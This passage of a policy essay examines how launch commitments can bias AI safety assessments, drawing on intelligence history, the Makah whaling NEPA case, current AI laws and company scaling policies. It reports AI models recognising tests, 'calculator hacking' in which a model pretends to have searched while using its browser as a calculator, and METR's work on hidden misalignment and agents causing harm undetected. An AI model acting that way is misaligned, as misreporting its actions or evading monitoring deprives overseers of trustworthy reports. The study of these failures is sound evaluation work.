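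Successful warnings can look like mistakes. Betts cites the historian Avi Shlaim's example of an attacker who calls off an invasion because the defenders expected it. The analysts who predicted the invasion then appear to have been wrong. Similarly, if a filter prevents every serious misuse of a model, customers may conclude that the model was never dangerous.

Some failures also stay hidden. An article published by the CIA argues that politicisation is comparatively well documented because people distort intelligence to influence decisions, and so have to do some of it in public. That is true of the Iraq paper, but less so of an assessment that someone quietly withholds. The public learned about the Cambodia draft about six years later, and only because the Senate investigated. A company that overruled its testers and had no visible accident might never face such an inquiry.

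It is therefore hard to say which way the sample is biased overall, and it is not a sound basis for estimating how often tests change releases. It is better evidence of how commitment to a release can affect an assessment, though even for that the sources are uneven. The complaints about GPT-4o came largely from anonymous staff, while most of what is known about the Astra decisions comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting them well.

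### What an outsider can look for

To decide whether leaders manipulated an estimate, Rovner looks first for documents that show pressure. If there are none, he asks whether several people independently complained of pressure, whether analysts suddenly abandoned their normal methods, and whether the text hides disagreements or gaps in knowledge. Kent's emails would meet the first test, but the April memo still stated its disagreements and gaps, so the emails show an attempt at manipulation that mostly failed. Changes in method are harder to judge in AI, because companies revise their tests for almost every model.

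The wording of a request for a second assessment is also informative. CSIS considers it normal for a policymaker to ask analysts to look again, but not to press for a particular answer. A legitimate request would usually point to new evidence or a flaw in the reasoning. According to Barnes and colleagues, the agencies had collected little new information about the gang before Kent asked for a revision.

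For an AI release, the most useful sign is a stop criterion, written before the tests, that states what result would delay the launch or change its terms. A plausible model should be able to produce that result, since a company can easily promise to stop for something that will never happen. OpenAI defined its Critical threshold before it tested Astra. For GPT-5.6, neither the company nor the government has named a test that the model had to pass.

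Outsiders also need system cards to state when the company set the launch date, when testers received the final version and when their findings were due. The launch date and the number of testers alone don't show whether the company had already promised the model to customers. If the company set the launch date first, readers should look for a fallback, such as the earlier version that OpenAI kept ready for GPT-4o.

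A company's past decisions are harder to fake than its policies. The most persuasive are those it changed after making a public promise, because changing course was difficult by then. In a small example from 2024, OpenAI promised GPT-4o's voice feature to some subscribers within weeks, then delayed that first release by about a month, at least partly for more safety work.

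## Rules that put assessment before commitment

A stop criterion or a fallback plan works best if the developer adopts it before promising anyone a launch. Laws and company policies can require this, but they also need a way to handle people who make the promise first. A US court faced that problem in a 2000 case about whales.

### Officials who promised first

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. If an agency doesn't know whether the effects will be significant, it writes a fairly short environmental assessment. If the effects will be significant, it must prepare a much longer environmental impact statement.

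The Makah, a Native American tribe in Washington state, gave up whaling in the 1920s and wanted to resume once gray whales had recovered. An 1855 treaty protected their right to hunt, but they needed the US government to obtain a quota from the International Whaling Commission. The dates below come from the Ninth Circuit's *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000) and NOAA Fisheries' *Makah Tribal Whale Hunt Chronology*.

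| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1995 | The tribe asks the Commerce Department for help |
| 22 March 1996 | The department's ocean agency, NOAA, signs an agreement to request a quota |
| June 1996 | The United States makes the request, then withdraws it for lack of votes |
| June 1997 | A lawyer for two campaign groups complains that NOAA has done no environmental study |
| 22 August 1997 | NOAA circulates a draft assessment |
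| 13 October 1997 | NOAA signs a second agreement with the tribe |
| 17 October 1997 | NOAA's final assessment finds no significant impact |
| 18 October 1997 | The commission approves a quota |
| 17 May 1999 | The tribe kills a whale |
| 9 June 2000 | The court rules that the assessment came too late |

Two of the three judges held that NOAA had broken the law by making a firm commitment before assessing the effects. They called the 1996 contract an "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources". If the assessment had then found serious harm, the agency might have had to break its contract. The two judges thought it highly likely that this prospect had slanted the assessment, although they did not identify an error in it.

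The ruling was narrow and still allows an agency to have a preferred option before it finishes a study. The judges contrasted the whaling contract with a tentative timetable that the US Forest Service could still change. By that standard, OpenAI's internal plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 would probably not count as a commitment, but a contract to supply the model to customers might.

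The judges also noted that NOAA could have made its promise conditional on the results of the study. AI developers could likewise announce a model, or sell early access to it, subject to specified test results. A conditional promise guards against late assessment and adds almost no delay, since the tests would have happened anyway. However, a company could make this safeguard useless by choosing a condition that the model is certain to meet.

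Judge Andrew Kleinfeld dissented. He accepted that an assessment must come before an irreversible commitment, but thought that NOAA had not yet made such a commitment, because the tribe still needed the commission's approval and then new US regulations before it could hunt. He thought a study at the stage the majority wanted would have been premature.

He also objected that the majority had thrown out an assessment without finding anything wrong with it. Agencies always want a particular answer, he argued, and judges who punish them for writing this down will only push the evidence into "the land of winks and nods". In his view, an assessment is useful mostly after officials have chosen a policy, because it gives their opponents information to fight the policy with.

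Kleinfeld's warning about hidden preferences also applies to AI companies, whose internal plans are much harder to obtain than a government contract. He proposes reading the assessment and looking for distortion, but this would often fail if the distortion lay in many small choices of wording, as Pillar suspected it did in the Iraq estimate. Readers of a system card have even less information with which to detect such distortion.

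### The same agency tries again

The majority openly questioned whether officials who had already promised their support could be trusted to take a fresh look. They considered ordering a full impact statement but settled for a new assessment "free of the previous taint". They also suspended the agreement and said that if the new assessment came back to court, the government would have to prove that the assessment was objective.

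NOAA dissolved the agreement and started again. In July 2001, 13 months after the ruling, it again found no significant impact. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Anderson v. Evans* (2002), the tribe had dropped its general geographic limits on the hunt after the public comment period closed. The final assessment therefore covered a plan that the public had no chance to discuss and that none of the underlying scientific studies had evaluated. The court held that substantial questions remained and that NOAA needed to prepare a full impact statement. It also ruled that the tribe had to comply with a separate law protecting marine mammals.

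NOAA finished the impact statement in November 2023 and approved the hunt in principle in June 2024. The tribe's permit application was open for comment the following spring. Little of this delay came from the ruling on timing, because the tribe also needed a waiver under the other law, and NOAA abandoned one draft statement and began another.

After 28 years the agency had arrived at the policy it supported in 1996. That does not prove bias, since the policy may have been right all along. But cancelling a contract does not remove the preference that led to it, and the 2001 assessment again had to be corrected from outside. If a developer's first tests are suspect because it had already promised the launch, having the same team repeat them for the same executives is a weak remedy. Tests by a different team, or by an outside body that can refuse to sign off, would be more convincing.

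### The old rule and its removal

The judges relied partly on regulations from 1978. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an impact statement had to be a means of assessing a proposal, "rather than justifying decisions already made". An agency had to prepare the statement for its own projects at the "go-no go" stage. For federal programmes for new technologies, the statement had to be available before investment reached a level likely to determine the programme's later development. A similar rule for AI would require an assessment before a company committed to a very large training run.

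These regulations are no longer in force. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order that had directed the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House advisory body, to write them. The council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) removed them effective 11 April 2025, and its final rule of the same title (2026) confirmed the removal on 8 January 2026. NEPA remains law, and each agency now writes its own procedures.

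The Council on Environmental Quality's nonbinding *Agency NEPA Procedures Template* keeps the rule that an agency should do nothing that would limit the choice of reasonable alternatives until it finishes its review, but drops the sentence about decisions already made. The template also applies the deadlines Congress set in 2023, which are one year for an assessment and two for an impact statement. Unless the agency grants an extension, it publishes the document on the last day "in as substantially complete form as is possible". Agencies therefore have a weaker rule against late assessments and a new incentive to produce short ones. In May 2025 the Supreme Court also told lower courts to defer more to agencies in these cases, so a challenge like the one in 2000 would probably be harder to win today.

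### What AI law requires before a release

The US National Environmental Policy Act applies to federal agencies and does not determine what they decide. AI laws apply to companies, but most also regulate procedure and disclosure more than the release itself.

| Rule | Required before release | Minimum time | Who can stop a release | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, which companies choose to sign | Assess severe risks, judge them acceptable and report to the EU's AI Office | 20 business days, as a guide for most tests | The European Commission, under the AI Act | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
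| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and, by launch, a report on the model | None | Nobody, under this law | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | None | Nobody, under this law | Attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Three proposals in Congress, none of them law | Government evaluations and, in one bill, approval | Not settled | The government | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |

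The EU code comes closest to a rule about timing. Signatories choose their criteria for acceptable risk in advance and run lighter tests at set points during development. They send the AI Office a report by the time the model goes on sale, though the office can allow up to 15 more business days for the full version. The code therefore addresses both late and short assessment. The obvious way to game the code is to choose lenient criteria, since each company writes its own. The 20 business days for outside testing would add about four weeks to a release if testers started only with the final model, and less if they had earlier versions.

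A company can also compare the penalty with the cost of delay. A fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days of revenue. For a company with sales of $20 billion a year, California's maximum penalty of $1 million equals less than half an hour of revenue. An order to withdraw a model would hurt far more than either penalty, but it would normally come after launch, as it did with Claude Fable 5.

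SB 53 mainly prevents companies from publishing safety reports late, as Google and xAI did in 2025. A company can still set a launch date before testing the model, provided that the report is ready by that date. The law also makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own published framework, so voluntary promises in the framework become enforceable. The developer can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that expected to fail its own test could therefore lawfully lower the standard beforehand.

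New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, which would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated follows California's approach and drops the prohibition. Neither state requires a pause between the last test and the launch. The federal executive order of June 2026 created only a voluntary period of early access for the government.

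Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, from December 2026, describes three proposals in Congress that would go further. All three would set up government evaluations and let officials block a dangerous model, and none would override stricter state laws.

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.
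- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models act in unintended ways that harm outsiders. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Requiring a regulator's approval would address early commitment most directly, because a company could not launch until the regulator had finished. It would also bring the problems of drug regulation. Companies would want a deadline for the regulator's decision, and evidence from the Food and Drug Administration suggests that drugs approved in a rush before a deadline may be somewhat less safe. A company could add to the pressure by announcing a launch date and letting customers blame the regulator for any delay.

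Evaluators inside a company could start work long before a release date was set. Liability would instead change the company's incentives. In the worked example of a test's value, the company bore 200 of the 600 units of harm and would have lost 300 by holding back. If the law made it bear more than 300, it would lose less by acting on a clear warning. However, the draft's liability rule covers a model's unintended actions, so it might do little about criminals who misuse a model that works as designed.

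### Promises to test during training

Some companies had tied tests to training progress before any of these laws existed. They usually measured progress in "effective compute", the amount of computation in a training run adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI promised tests at every doubling in its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023. Google DeepMind aimed in 2024 to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of further training. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a new assessment after a fourfold increase or six months of improvements.

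If effective compute grew 16-fold between two models, OpenAI's rule would have triggered four rounds of tests, Anthropic's two and Google DeepMind's one. These triggers address late assessment because they depend on the model's development, not its launch. The tests need not cause delays, because testers can examine a saved checkpoint while training continues. But each company estimates its own effective compute, and a company in a hurry could estimate low or make the interim tests superficial. Better post-training or supporting software can also make a model more capable without adding much computation, which is presumably why two of the three rules included a time limit.

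A test during training matters only if the company will stop when the result is bad. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release if a model's abilities outgrew the required safeguards. It dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The Next Web reported in November that critics still cited the change when they organised a public statement calling Anthropic unsafe.

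Anthropic's argument has some force. A company that pauses alone loses revenue and influence, and may not delay the dangerous ability by much. But such a promise is meant to hold even when keeping it hurts the company, and Anthropic already faced strong competition when it made the promise in 2023. Whatever the merits of the new policy, outsiders can no longer rely on the old promise to predict how Anthropic would respond to a bad result.

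OpenAI kept more of its commitment, except that one clause lets it lower its requirements if a less careful rival releases a dangerous system first. OpenAI must still be more protective than that rival, but the less careful the rival is, the lower OpenAI's requirements can fall. An outside body could judge whether the clause's conditions were met without the pressure of losing customers to the rival, though this would take a few days or weeks.

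### A shared point at which to stop

If fear of rivals is the main reason for refusing to pause, a common rule could remove that reason. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, sets out the company's proposal. He wants governments to agree on how to measure AI's contribution to its own development and on "shared safety bars" for slowing or stopping. He writes that developers should slow the growth in abilities if they cannot otherwise meet a bar. He also wants mandatory national rules for the few laboratories with the most capable models, and industry standards in the meantime.

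The worked example shows why this might help. Suppose a company loses 300 units by holding back, 200 of them because business moves to competitors. If the competitors have to stop at the same point, the company loses only 100 by holding back, which is less than the 200 units of harm it would bear itself. It would then gain by acting on a warning it would otherwise have ignored.

Shared bars would mainly address late assessment, because the companies would agree on the criterion before any of them had a particular model to sell. Lehane gives no figures for the bars, and a vague bar would be easy to game. A company could dispute the measurement, or train a model to score just below the bar. A developer outside the agreement would still have a reason to race, and so would its rivals. The delay could range from nothing to an indefinite halt, so companies would have a strong interest in where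 the bar was set.

Lehane also endorsed four California bills that had passed the legislature, two of which deal with who does the assessing. SB 813 would create a process for designating qualified independent assessors, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and follow rules on independence. Such rules address assessments that merely approve a decision already made, though an auditor who depends on repeat business from three or four companies may still hesitate to displease them.

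### Reviews on their own timetable

Assessors can also separate their work from launches altogether. When Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026, it committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, covering its models and safeguards as a whole. Launches don't have to wait for these reports, so the people writing them have less reason to hurry or to reach a convenient answer. The reports can also cover models the company uses only internally.

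Separating periodic reports from launch dates also makes the reports easy to ignore. A company can launch several models between two reports, and it writes the reports itself. It could also choose a reporting date just before a worrying new model is ready. A stronger rule would require the company to update its latest report before any release that went beyond that report's assumptions, but this would tie the report to the launch date again.

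On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of a claim in Anthropic's report that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But it found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

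If the models are safe mainly because they cannot yet do enough damage, a reader should trust the conclusion that they are safe less with each more capable release. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 between July and the publication of METR's review, so the review came too late for those decisions, though it could inform the next ones. The review is also good evidence that the process was not purely a matter of ratifying the company's decisions, since METR accepted the company's conclusion but rejected much of the reasoning for it.

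METR has tried a broader approach that starts with the company instead of a single model. It carried out one exercise in February and March 2026, which it reported in May, and another from August to October. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes to study three things inside a developer:

- past incidents, and whether training may be hiding signs of worse misalignment
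- whether the company's own AI agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them
- how much AI is speeding up the development of more capable AI

None of these questions depends on a launch date, and a test of one finished model could hardly answer them. The approach therefore addresses the problem of late assessment, and it gives assessors several weeks to work. It does not delay releases, though it takes up staff time at the developer. Its weakness is that participation is voluntary. A developer could withhold its worst incidents, define "incident" narrowly or decline the next round, and METR would have trouble knowing what it had missed.

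### Forecasting behaviour from old conversations

A different way to save time is to prepare most of the test before the model exists. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI has tried on four models in its GPT-5 series. It works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
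2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Use other AI models to search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and to count known kinds such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool.
4. Treat each count as a forecast of how often the released model will misbehave in that way.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare.

Ordinary safety tests use prompts that someone wrote or picked because they were difficult, so they show what a model does under stress but not how often a fault will occur in normal use. Models also tend to recognise these tests. In this study, an AI detector labelled at least 98.9% of the trajectories from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. The simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on all three of the team's measures of test awareness.

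The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The simplest test was to predict whether each would become more or less common with a new model. In 13 cases, OpenAI's existing difficult prompts also yielded a prediction and the real rate changed by at least half. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these, and the prompts in 7. Most forecasts of the actual rate were within a factor of five.

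Many of these results are retrospective, but the team publicly registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4, which allows a fairer test. The table shows the probability of an advantage at least as large as the one observed if the simulation were no better than the alternative, so low figures favour the simulation.

| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | Compared with assuming no change | Compared with the difficult prompts |
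|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, before release | 64% | 13% |
| 20 April, improved after release but before the team saw the outcomes | 20% | 0.6% |
| Final, after the team corrected errors in the comparison figures | 66% | 4.7% |

The only forecasts available in time for the release did not clearly beat either alternative. The improved forecasts did better against the difficult prompts, but still did not clearly beat the assumption that nothing would change. That assumption was hard to beat because GPT-5.4 behaved much like its predecessor in many categories. In the 11 categories where the real rate changed by at least half, the final forecasts were closer in 8. This is encouraging because developers most need forecasts when a model's behaviour has changed, but the sample is small.

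The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. It attributes the error to differences between the simulated and real software, which it says it has since fixed. A retrospective check found that the method would have revealed this behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

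The method mainly helps when assessment time is short, because nobody has to write new prompts during the access window. It might well have helped with the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, since that fault appeared in everyday conversations. It is much less suited to finding rare catastrophic failures. If a model failed this way once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million would have only about a 10% chance of including a case, and the developer would need to simulate about 30 million to have a 95% chance.

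Agents that use tools are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and websites that change. Letting an unreleased model act on real files and websites could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead had another AI model imitate the tools' responses, using a copy of the relevant code and records of earlier responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When another model was asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones, it picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to guessing. This method could make tests before internal use safer and more realistic.

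Public forecasts also offer some protection against assessments that merely ratify a decision already made. A company that predicts a low rate of deception before launch will look bad if the real rate is 20 times higher. Williams and colleagues disclosed their own errors, including one that had favoured their method. A less scrupulous developer could leave out awkward categories, adjust the graders or publish only the forecasts that came true. Developers could avoid suspicion of this by registering every forecast before release, along with the rate at which they would postpone the launch.

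If the software is ready, the forecast should add little delay. Checking it takes longer. The team measured GPT-5.4's real behaviour between 7 and 21 days after release. Outsiders would need access to the model before its release, but they could make their own forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Using these older conversations raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the forecasts are still accurate enough to catch a large change.
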